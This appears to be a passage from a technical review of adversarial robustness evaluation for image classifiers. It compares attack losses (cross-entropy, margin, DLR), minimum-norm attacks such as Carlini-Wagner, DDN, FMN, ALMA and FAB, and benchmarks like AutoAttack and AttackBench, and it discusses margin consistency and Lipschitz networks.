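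The gain from adding a second attack depends on how much it overlaps with the first. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* added PGD on cross-entropy to its own attack, which already follows the cross-entropy direction for its first 25 steps. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, the addition lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.03 points.

### AutoAttack

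AutoAttack is the standard ensemble. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for a particular defence:

- APGD on untargeted cross-entropy, with one run.
- APGD on targeted DLR, with one run for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image.
- The targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a linearised boundary, again with nine classes.
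- Square Attack, which proposes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's scores, and no gradients.

The three gradient attacks take 100 iterations per run, and Square Attack can query the model up to 5,000 times. An image that withstands all four attacks therefore requires 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 further forward passes.

Croce and Hein compared each of the four attacks with the best single attack on every model, and each fell well short on at least one. The largest shortfall was 89 points for cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted DLR. Targeted DLR had its largest shortfall on a network whose output jumps as the input changes, which makes its gradients unreliable. Robust accuracy on that network was 32.34% under targeted DLR, 20.44% under Square Attack and 18.50% under all four attacks together.

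Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy despite its weaker record, partly because it did best on defences that add randomness to the classifier. In all nine of their tests on such defences, robust accuracy under APGD was 0.6 to 5.4 points lower with cross-entropy than with DLR. A randomised classifier may return the correct label on the next try if the input is only just across the decision boundary. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the true class's probability down, which makes the error more likely to persist.

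AutoAttack's figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* combined 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks and found robust accuracy 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's figure on nine of them. The difference was 0.99 points on the tenth, another network labelled "Mixing". The known error for conventionally trained networks is therefore a few images in a thousand, though new attacks could increase it.

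Many users don't have enough compute to run the full version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40, and reports accuracies about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench. The paper applies the same settings to all its models and argues that its comparisons are unaffected. This argument is reasonable when the gaps between defences are large, but the reduced attack would overstate the robustness of a defence whose remaining weaknesses take more steps to find.

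### Baselines and budgets

Most comparisons of losses come from researchers proposing a new one, who choose what to compare it with. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* compares its probability margin loss with cross-entropy, DLR and the margin loss in one table. MIFPE, which did better on nearly all of the 29 networks, appears only in the next table. The paper is good evidence for MIFPE because its authors had no stake in that loss. Yu and colleagues, who refined MIFPE in 2025, list cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and the original MIFPE as the losses they outperform, but not the method of switching losses halfway, which was stronger than MIFPE on 18 of the same 29 networks.

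A baseline can also be badly configured. In Yu and Xu's ℓ∞ test, the rival attack GAMA-PGD came within about half a point of MIFPE on 18 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Under ℓ2, it was 4.6 to 8.5 points weaker than plain cross-entropy on all seven networks. Losses rarely differ that much under ℓ2, so unsuitable settings are a more likely cause than a weak loss.

Setting the ℓ∞ budget to 255/255 tests an attack without comparing it to another attack. At that budget, the attacker may replace an image with any other image, so the true robust accuracy of any useful classifier is zero. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) ran this test with APGD on cross-entropy, and one model kept some of its accuracy even after extensive tuning, which showed that the attack had failed. The researchers switched to what they call a modified DLR loss, but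 the formula they print has no denominator, which makes it the margin loss. Results labeled "DLR" in different papers may therefore come from different losses, so the formula is worth checking before comparing them.

Which attack succeeds more often can depend on the budget. On the adversarially trained ResNet-34 of Liu and colleagues, the CW attack beat PGD by 1.1 points at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but trailed it by 0.3 points at 8/255 and by 1.5 at 12/255. On CIFAR-100, CW was still ahead at 8/255 and fell behind at 12/255. One possible reason is that the attacks can reach more classes with a larger budget, so following a mixture of directions hurts PGD less.

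Rankings of defences are just as sensitive to the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied the budget around RobustBench's and ranked the defences with AutoAttack at each budget. Under ℓ2, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two.

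## Finding the smallest perturbation

An attack with a fixed budget can use all of it, but a minimum-norm attack also has to keep the perturbation small. Many minimum-norm attacks add the perturbation's size to the loss, so the magnitude of the loss gradient matters as well as its direction.

### The penalty formulation

Carlini and Wagner put both aims into a single function. To make the classifier output a target class t, they minimise

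‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the perturbation, f is an objective that falls as the input approaches class t, and c is a positive weight. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised a similar sum, with the weight on the distance instead.

In the three-class example (z1 = 3, z2 = 2 + 0.5a, z3 = 1 + 4b), let class 3 be the target. Let f be the lead of the highest-scoring other class over class 3, or zero once class 3 is ahead. As b increases from 0 with a = 0, f is 2 − 4b until the boundary at b = 0.5. The sum is therefore b² + c(2 − 4b), which is lowest at b = 2c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at b = 0.2, short of the boundary. With c = 0.25, it reaches the boundary. Any larger c leads to the same point, because f stays at zero beyond the boundary.

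The right c differs from image to image, so Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. If the attack reaches the target, they try a smaller c, and if it fails, a larger one. On handwritten digits, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. A large c does no harm in the toy example, but because gradient descent takes steps of finite size, a large c can send the first steps wherever f falls fastest, and the attack may end up at a more distant part of the boundary. On 70% of attempts, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found with any c, and on 98% it was within 30%.

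The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner do this with a change of variables,

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1),

and optimise w instead of δ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every choice of w gives a valid image. They compared this with two alternatives. Clipping the image after each step can upset optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the input away from where the optimiser left it. Clipping inside the objective creates flat spots, where a pixel far outside the range has no gradient to bring it back. The change of variables has a milder version of that problem. The slope of a pixel x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), so pixels close to black or white respond slowly.

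Rounding can also undo very small perturbations, since a stored image has only 256 levels per pixel. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner repaired the adversarial example by changing one pixel value at a time.

### Seven candidate objectives

Carlini and Wagner wanted an objective that is zero or less exactly when the classifier outputs the target class, and they tested seven candidates. In the table, p_t and z_t are the target's probability and logit, and p_max and z_max are the highest probability and logit among the other classes. The notation (u)⁺ means the larger of u and zero, and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of it.

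| Objective | Formula as printed | Zero or less when | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 − (−log p_t) | p_t is at most 0.37 | No |
| f2 | (p_max − p_t)⁺ | p_t is at least p_max | Yes |
| f3 | softplus(p_max − p_t) − log 2 | p_t is at least p_max | Yes |
| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | p_t is at least 0.5 | Too strict |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | Never defined | No |
| f6 | (z_max − z_t)⁺ | z_t is at least z_max | Yes |
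| f7 | softplus(z_max − z_t) − log 2 | z_t is at least z_max | Yes |

("Yes" ignores exact ties.)

The printed f1 has the wrong sign. It is normally negative at the original image, where the target's probability p_t is tiny, and minimising it would move the image away from the target. Reversing the sign gives targeted cross-entropy minus 1, which is zero or less when p_t is at least 0.37. This still does not meet the condition that the function be zero or less exactly when the image is classified as the target. An image with p_t = 0.40 is classified as another class if that class has probability 0.60, and an image with p_t = 0.30 is classified as the target if every other class has a lower probability.

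The quantity inside the logarithm in f5 is never positive, because no probability exceeds 1. The most likely correction is −log(2p_t), which is zero or less when p_t is at least 0.5.

That threshold is stricter than necessary, both here and in f4. A target with probability 0.4 is the predicted class if two others have 0.3 each, but f4 is still positive. In the three-class example, class 3 becomes the most likely class at b = 0.5 but only reaches a probability of 0.5 at b = 0.58, so an attack using f4 would have to go 16% further.

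### How the objectives performed

In each of 1,000 random attempts, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c, running Adam, a standard optimiser, for 10,000 steps per value. The table shows the mean ℓ2 distance on handwritten digits with the change of variables, and the success rate in brackets. They report the same ordering on CIFAR-10.

| Objective | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
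|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (cross-entropy) | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 (probability margin) | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 (logit margin) | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

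With random targets, f2 has the smallest mean perturbation, 3.22, but that doesn't make it the better loss function. Its mean covers only the 44% of attempts that succeeded, which were probably the easy ones, while the mean for f6 covers every attempt.

The other columns support this reading. Harder targets need larger perturbations, as the f6 means show, yet the mean for f2 falls from 4.55 to 2.93 as the targets get harder and f2 succeeds less often. With the easiest targets, where f2 succeeds most often, its mean is more than twice that of f6. When Carlini and Wagner clipped the image after each step instead of changing variables, f2 succeeded on 74% of random targets, but its mean rose to 15.06, compared with 3.41 for f6.

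Cross-entropy always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25% to 29% larger than those of f6. Carlini and Wagner describe it as the worst of the seven objectives, but it would be fairer to call it the worst of the four that always worked, since f2, f3 and f4 failed on about half of the random targets.

### Why a single weight may not suit the whole path

Their explanation is that c has to keep the objective and the distance in balance along the whole path from the image to the boundary. The attack leaves the image only if c is larger than one divided by the length of the objective's gradient there. They measured an average gradient of about 2^−20 (one millionth) around the image and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, so c must be about a million to start the attack. Near the boundary, the same c gives the objective about half a million times as much pull as the distance, so the attack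 does little to keep the perturbation small. When they let c range from 10^−10 to 10^10, the average c for f4 was 10^6.

(This argument uses the plain distance. The squared distance has no gradient at the image, so any positive c would move the input a little, but with an objective this flat it would soon stop.)

Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The gradient of the logit-based loss f6 therefore stays about the same size, and one value of c works for the whole path.

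The explanation fits f2, f3 and f4, which use probabilities, but not targeted cross-entropy, which uses the logarithm of a probability. We can see the difference if we multiply the logits in the three-class example by 10, so that the classifier starts out confident. The table shows how fast each quantity changes as b increases.

| Quantity | Rate at (0, 0) | Rate at the boundary with class 3 |
|---|---|---|
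| Probability of class 3 | 0.00000008 | 10 |
| Cross-entropy for class 3 | 40 | 20 |
| Lead of class 1 over class 3 | 40 | 40 |

In absolute value, the rate for the probability grows by a factor of about 120 million, while the rate for cross-entropy only halves, because the logarithm divides the probability's gradient by the probability itself, which cancels the tiny factor in that gradient.

Carlini and Wagner nevertheless give 2^−20 as the initial gradient of f1. Cross-entropy on the true class starts with a gradient that small when the network is confident, but it doesn't depend on the target class, so an attack using it could hardly have reached every chosen class.

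The results for f5 add to the doubt. With the corrections suggested above, f1 and f5 both equal targeted cross-entropy plus a constant, so they have the same gradient and the two attacks should have performed almost identically. But their means on random targets were 4.35 and 3.58, so at least one attack must have used a different function from its corrected formula. If f5 was in fact targeted cross-entropy, it came within about 3% of the logit margin on random targets and 7% on the hardest ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using raw probabilities but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

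### A result that points the other way

Ozbulak and colleagues found that targeted cross-entropy needed a smaller ℓ2 perturbation than the margin loss did. They plot the sizes without giving exact figures. Several differences in set-up could explain why their result conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's.

Their attack has no distance term and no c, and in this comparison it rescales every step to a fixed total size. The gradient's length therefore has no effect, which removes the problem Carlini and Wagner blame for the poor results of f1.

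They also measure the perturbation when the prediction first changes to the target. Carlini and Wagner's attack continues after that and can take thousands of steps to reduce the distance. The best loss may depend on when the perturbation is measured, because measuring at the first crossing favours a loss that takes a direct route to the boundary, while measuring at the end favours one that works well with the distance term.

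The margin loss also differed slightly. Ozbulak and colleagues set the confidence parameter κ to 20, while Carlini and Wagner's comparison used no extra confidence. This alone should not matter before the input crosses the decision boundary, since κ only determines how far the target's lead can grow afterwards. However, they also multiplied the gradients of the two logits by separate factors, which would change the direction of the step if the factors were unequal.

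The number of classes may also matter. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes, while Carlini and Wagner's networks for digits and CIFAR-10 had only ten. With more classes, the target has to outscore more alternatives. The margin loss compares the target with one other class at a time, and Lin and colleagues showed that such an attack can get stuck alternating between two of them. Cross-entropy pushes down the scores of all the likely alternatives at once.

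The missing distance term and the early measurement seem the most likely causes, because they relate directly to the reason Carlini and Wagner give. Running both losses in both attacks on the same images would test this, but neither paper does so.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *LP-BFGS Attack*, come closer by putting cross-entropy and the margin loss into the same penalty formula. Their untargeted attack changes a limited number of pixel values and chooses its steps using estimates of the second derivatives. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with 100 values to change, the success rate was 97% for cross-entropy and 98% for the margin loss, but the mean ℓ2 perturbation was 3.94 for cross-entropy and 1.13 for the margin loss. On an ImageNet ResNet-34 with 1,000 values to change, cross-entropy succeeded on 98% of images with a mean perturbation of 12.75, and the margin loss succeeded on 84% with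 a mean of 2.69.

These differences are much larger than Carlini and Wagner's 25%, probably because Zhang and colleagues fixed c at 1,000. With κ = 0, the margin loss stops decreasing once the attack reaches the boundary, while cross-entropy keeps decreasing as the attack moves past it. In the three-class example, an attack on class 3 with targeted cross-entropy ends at the boundary if c is 0.43 but continues to b = 0.72 if c is 1. The same pattern appears on the CIFAR-10 network, where the adversarial examples had an average confidence of 0.95 with cross-entropy and 0.44 with the margin loss. The larger perturbations therefore mostly reflect how far the cross-entropy attack continued after it had succeeded. A binary search for the smallest working c would remove much of this excess.

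### Attacks that don't fix the weight

Searching for the weight c requires running the whole attack many times. Later attacks either adjust the balance between loss and distance during a single run or use no weight.

Decoupled direction and norm (DDN), an ℓ2 attack by Rony and colleagues from 2019, uses cross-entropy. Each iteration takes a step along the normalised gradient and then rescales the whole perturbation to a set length. DDN reduces that length by a few per cent if the current point is misclassified and increases it by a few per cent otherwise. The attack therefore stays near the boundary, and the loss affects only the perturbation's direction. In the three-class example, it would settle near (0.02, 0.50), at a distance of 0.5005, almost exactly the input margin of 0.5. The cross-entropy gradient first points 19 degrees away from the shortest route, but close to the boundary nearly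 all of it comes from class 3.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, also alternates between changing the perturbation's direction and changing its length, but it uses the margin loss. Until it finds a misclassified point, it estimates the distance to the boundary from the gap-to-gradient ratio. After that, it reduces the permitted length when the current point is misclassified and increases it otherwise. FMN supports four norms, including ℓ0, which counts the changed pixels. In the three-class example, an untargeted run would move toward class 2, the runner-up, and end at (2, 0), four times as far away as the nearest boundary point. A run targeting class 3 would find the correct distance.

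The augmented Lagrangian attack (ALMA) keeps a penalty but changes its weight at every step. It increases the weight while the input is still correctly classified and reduces it once the input is safely across the boundary. Its loss is a variant of DLR, so a given weight has a similar effect on networks whose logits differ in scale.

Croce and Hein's FAB uses projections instead of a penalty. Like DeepFool, it treats each logit gap as linear and picks the class with the smallest gap-to-gradient ratio, which is class 3 in the three-class example. It projects both the current point and the original image onto that class's estimated boundary, keeping the pixels valid, and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Projecting the original image too keeps the attack from drifting away from it. Whenever FAB crosses the boundary, it moves part of the way back towards the original image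 and repeats the projection step.

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues start from an image that the network already assigns to another class. They find a point on the boundary between this image and the original by binary search, then follow the boundary towards the original. At each step, they use the margin's gradient to approximate the boundary as flat and look for the point on this approximation closest to the original, limiting the step's length so that the approximation stays reasonable. The margin only defines the boundary, so they don't have to trade it off against distance.

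They compared this attack with DDN and the CW attack on six networks, after tuning each attack's settings for each network. The table shows the median ℓ2 perturbation for untargeted attacks.

| Network | CW attack | DDN | Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, adversarial training | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| Digits, provable defence | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Digits, defensive distillation | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
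| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Small ImageNet images, logit pairing | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the first network, the CW attack's median distance was 2.8 times that of Brendel and colleagues' attack, although both attacks use the margin between the top two classes. The search method mattered far more there than the choice between cross-entropy and the logit margin did in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. On the third and fourth networks, all three attacks found almost the same distance.

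### AttackBench

For each attack, *AttackBench* plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget and measures the area under the curve, which is smaller for stronger attacks. It also builds a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches this reference on every image, and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within the range of budgets.

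The benchmark allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It turns fixed-budget attacks such as APGD into minimum-norm attacks by running them at up to ten perturbation budgets. It doubles or halves the budget until it has bracketed the smallest one that works, then uses binary search to narrow the range.

The table shows ℓ2 scores on five CIFAR-10 networks. The results for DDN come from the FoolBox library and the others from AdvLib.

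| Network | DDN (cross-entropy) | FMN (margin) | ALMA (DLR variant) | FAB (linearised gaps) | CW attack (margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.0% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 96.6% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Certified defence | 88.7% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 86.1% | 58.2% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 97.9% | 93.7% | 62.5% | 97.4% | 81.3% |
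| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2% | 81.2% | 37.6% | 1.2% | 79.0% |

On the first two networks, all five attacks come within 5 points of each other, so the loss can't matter much there. The attacks differ more on the other three defences. FAB fails almost completely on the last network, whose output jumps as the input changes. FAB relies at every step on the gap-to-gradient ratio, which is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary when the output jumps. DDN uses only the direction of the gradient, and its performance drops much less.

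The limit on passes puts the CW attack at a disadvantage. Carlini and Wagner's experiment used 200,000 optimisation steps per attempt, or about 400,000 passes. FAB's method also requires many passes. On the undefended network, it made 1,620 backward passes and 361 forward passes, which is consistent with computing a separate gradient for each of the nine wrong classes at every step.

DDN and APGD tie for first place in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, with an average score of 92.9%, and both used cross-entropy. DDN also ranks first in ℓ2 on ImageNet. Attacks that use cross-entropy can therefore find small perturbations, at least when they don't add it to the distance. *AttackBench* emphasises that nearly all of the top attacks normalise or project the gradient and change their step size as they run.

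APGD allows a more direct comparison of losses because its original code used cross-entropy and the AdvLib version uses DLR. In ℓ2, cross-entropy scored 0.3 to 10.5 points higher on four of the five CIFAR-10 networks, and DLR scored 3 points higher on the network with obfuscated gradients. But on ImageNet, the original version scored 36.2% and AdvLib's scored 95.9%. *AttackBench* mentions the different losses when discussing this gap, but cross-entropy is unlikely to be the main cause, since the top-ranked DDN uses it too. The two versions also implement the attack and its search over budgets differently.

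Implementation problems affected other attacks more obviously. The attack of Brendel and colleagues scored among the worst in the benchmark. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the FoolBox version succeeded on 5.4% of the images, but the network misclassifies 5.2% without any attack. It used 634 forward passes and no backward passes. It had evidently failed to find starting points and never computed a gradient, so its low score doesn't measure how well the attack follows the boundary.

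### Combining minimum-norm attacks

No attack in the benchmark matched the reference on every image, which suggests combining attacks. Scionis and colleagues did this in 2026 on 30 defended networks, using a pool that included DDN, FMN, ALMA and a new minimum-norm version of APGD.

The new version, APGD_min, starts with a budget equal to a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary. Like FMN, it then shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far after each success and expands it after each failure. It can use either the cross-entropy or the DLR loss.

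Scionis and colleagues built an ensemble by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improved the average score most per extra pass. They chose the allocation on 17 networks and tested it on the other 13. At the standard ℓ2 budgets, their ensemble of 12,000 passes per image reduced robust accuracy on those 13 networks by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was on an ImageNet network, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

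AutoAttack used fewer passes in these tests, averaging at most about 7,000 per image on any network. This doesn't explain the ℓ2 result, because an ensemble of only 4,000 passes already matched or beat AutoAttack in ℓ2 on all 13 networks. Croce and Hein had found that the choice of loss hardly mattered for APGD in ℓ2, so the improvement probably comes from better search methods. Half of the 12,000 passes in the ℓ2 ensemble went to primal-dual gradient descent, another attack that adjusts its penalty weight as it runs, and a quarter went to ALMA. DDN ranked first in *AttackBench* but received none, presumably because the other attacks already covered the images it does well on.

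The allocation is also some evidence that, on some images, cross-entropy found smaller perturbations than DLR did, even with the same attack and several random starts. APGD_min received 4,300 passes with DLR and 3,200 with cross-entropy in ℓ∞, and 1,800 and 1,100 respectively in ℓ2. The selection procedure could have used some of the cross-entropy passes for further runs with DLR, but cross-entropy improved the score more per pass.

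## Does the logit margin track distance in trained networks?

In the three-class example, the point with the smaller logit margin can be farther from the boundary. But the slopes in that example differ by a factor of eight, and slopes in trained networks may vary less. If they do, we could identify the inputs closest to a decision boundary from a single forward pass, without running an attack.

### Distance in feature space

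The last layer of a network computes the logits linearly from the features, so the boundaries in feature space are flat. With w_i for the weight vector of class i, the exact distance to a tie with that class is

(z_y − z_i) / ‖w_y − w_i‖_q.

The logit margin is therefore proportional to distance if all the weight vectors are equally far apart. The three-class example does not meet this condition. With a and b as the features, its weight vectors are (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 4), so the weight vector for class 1 is 0.5 from that for class 2 but 4 from that for class 3.

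Unequal spacing has little effect on how well the logit margin tracks distance in trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues replaced the logit margin with the exact feature-space distance on 26 networks, and the rank correlation with input-space distance changed by at most 0.04. Most of the mismatch must therefore arise in the earlier layers, which turn pixels into features. The same small change in the pixels can move the features far for one image and hardly at all for another, and no theorem rules this out.

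### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margin and input margin rank all inputs in the same order, even if the two margins aren't proportional. They define the logit margin as the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, whether or not the prediction is correct, because the true class is unknown when the network is in use.

They prove that margin consistency is exactly what a user needs to identify vulnerable inputs, meaning those with an input margin of at most ε, by their logit margins. In a margin-consistent network, the threshold is the logit margin of the vulnerable input with the largest input margin. The vulnerable inputs are exactly those with logit margins at or below this threshold.

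Conversely, logit margins can rank two inputs in the opposite order from their distances to the decision boundary, as they do for (0, 0) and (1, −1) in the three-class example. For ε = 0.5, only (0, 0) is vulnerable, but its logit margin is 1 and that of (1, −1) is 0.5, so any threshold high enough to flag (0, 0) also flags (1, −1).

Real networks are only partly consistent. Kendall's τ measures how consistent they are as the share of pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so τ = 0.75 means the two orderings match on 87.5% of pairs.

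Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margins by running FAB, which searches for the nearest boundary point, on all 10,000 test images with no limit on the perturbation. The results are upper estimates, because FAB can miss the nearest point. As a check, they compared the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

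| Robustly trained networks | Norm | Number of networks | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DI0 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, XU80 | ℓ∞ | 1 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, all others | ℓ∞ | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

(The paper's text puts the highest correlation at 0.86.)

On most robust networks, inputs with a smaller logit margin are usually closer to the decision boundary. But on the 30 CIFAR networks other than DI0 and XU80, a margin threshold that catches 95% of the inputs vulnerable at 8/255 also flags between 12% and 33% of the inputs that are not vulnerable. On DI0 and XU80, such a threshold flags about 83% of them.

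The correlation also holds only within one network. For the same budget, the threshold for catching 95% of vulnerable inputs is a logit margin of 1.2 on one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 on another. An input with a margin of 5 would be flagged as vulnerable only on the second, so comparing the logit margins of two networks is a poor way to judge which is more robust. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore set each network's threshold by attacking 500 random images, then estimate robust accuracy on the full test set from logit margins alone. They report that this works well on the consistent networks and poorly on DI0 and XU80.

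Robustness doesn't explain the differences in τ. XU80 has the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ test, and the least robust of the 19 has a τ of 0.75. Ngnawé and colleagues left out undefended networks because nearly every input to such a network is close to a boundary, so the high correlations are evidence only about robustly trained networks.

### The two exceptions

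DI0 comes from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), and XU80 from *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023). Both methods train the network to enlarge the input margin. The margin-consistency paper credits DI0 to a different group in one table, but to Ding in the text and another table.

Ding and colleagues look for the shortest successful perturbation of each correctly classified training image, then adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss at the perturbed image. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the input margin with respect to the parameters is a multiple of the loss gradient at that image. Lowering the loss at this boundary point therefore pushes the boundary away from the original image.

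The ordinary margin loss made their training unstable because its gradient jumps when the top rival changes. They replaced it with a soft version,

log( Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) ) − z_y,

which is zero where p_y = 1/2. That surface lies on the near side of the decision boundary or touches it, so the distance to it is a lower bound on the input margin. In the three-class example, it is about 0.38 away and the true boundary is 0.5 away. The input gradient of the soft loss is parallel to that of cross-entropy, which gives cross-entropy a geometric meaning of its own. For a confident network, the cross-entropy gradient approximates the shortest way to the surface p_y = 1/2, which may not be the shortest way to a change of label.

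Xu and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training can move the decision boundary closer to images that are already near it. They computed how the boundary moves relative to each image during one training step on two partly trained networks. Among images within 8/255 of the boundary, it moved closer to 28.8% on one network and 29.4% on the other. Their method, DyART, computes the gradient of a soft version of the input margin and gives the most weight to the images with the smallest margins.

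They call Ding and colleagues' method indirect because it averages cross-entropy over boundary points, although Ding and colleagues call it direct. Either way, both exceptions come from training that targets the input margin.

It is less clear that this training lowers the correlation. It might do so by adjusting the network mainly at boundary points, whose distance varies from image to image, while only loosely constraining the logit gap at the image itself. Adversarial training with a fixed budget instead perturbs every image by up to the same distance, which may make the gap track distance more consistently across images.

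The ℓ2 results count against a simple version of this explanation. One of the ten ℓ2 networks, labelled DI02, is very probably the ℓ2 network from Ding and colleagues that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attacked, since both have a clean accuracy of 88.02%. Its τ of 0.66 is the lowest of the ten, but only slightly below the next lowest, 0.69.

The features of the two exceptions, DI0 and XU80, contain more information about distance than their logit margins do. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input margin from the features, using 5,000 training images. This raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 for DI0 and from 0.43 to 0.62 for XU80.

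Increasing an estimate of the input margin does not necessarily increase the margin itself. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) trained a small CIFAR-10 network with several methods, including DyART and versions of Elsayed and colleagues' method, which enlarges the gap-to-gradient ratio. The table shows the network from each method that looked most robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

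| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD with cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Larger gap-to-gradient ratio, best version | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The second network looks the most robust under cross-entropy but has almost no robustness. This is likely because its training treats the gradient norm as a constant when updating the parameters. Training can then raise the ratio only by raising the logit gap, and large gaps make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Brooks and colleagues don't report the size of the logits, but running APGD with the margin loss would test this explanation.

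They conclude that more accurate estimates of the input margin do not necessarily improve robustness. But their comparison can't support this conclusion, because it relies on cross-entropy attacks against networks that have essentially no robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Networks whose output bounds the distance

Ngnawé and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz bound does not guarantee margin consistency. If the logit margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, it can be at most L times the input margin, but a distant input can still have a small logit margin. In the three-class example, L is 4. The logit margin of 1 at (0, 0) is below 4 × 0.5, and the logit margin of 0.5 at (1, −1) is below 4 × 1. Both points satisfy the bound, even though (1, −1) has the larger input margin and the smaller logit margin.

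Consistency also requires the logit margin to grow at a similar rate for different inputs as they get farther from the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that this happens when the layers before the last preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least perpendicular to the boundary. These layers can't preserve all distances, since they reduce 3,072 pixel values to far fewer features. In their tests, the distance between the features of an image and those of its adversarial example correlated with both margins. This fits the hypothesis, but consistency also requires the factor to be similar from image to image.

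Some networks have a known Lipschitz constant by design. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, describes the most common method, making every layer 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 if the largest singular value of its weight matrix is at most 1, and ReLU always is. A network that chains such layers is also 1-Lipschitz.

With two classes and a single 1-Lipschitz score F, positive for one class and negative for the other, |F(x)| never exceeds the distance to the boundary. One forward pass therefore gives a guaranteed radius, but this radius is too small wherever |F| grows more slowly than the distance. Signed-distance classifiers aim to close this gap by keeping the gradient of F at length 1. Brau and colleagues explain that if the gradient has length 1 throughout a region around the boundary, then F near the boundary equals the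 distance to it, with a sign that shows the side.

In principle, a 1-Lipschitz constraint does not reduce accuracy, because it excludes no decision boundary. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that any two-class classifier has a signed distance function, which makes the same predictions and gives the largest possible guarantee. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) briefly proves that this function is always 1-Lipschitz. If x and x′ are on the same side of the boundary, the triangle inequality limits the difference in their distances to it to ‖x − x′‖. If they are on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances add up to at most ‖x − x′‖.

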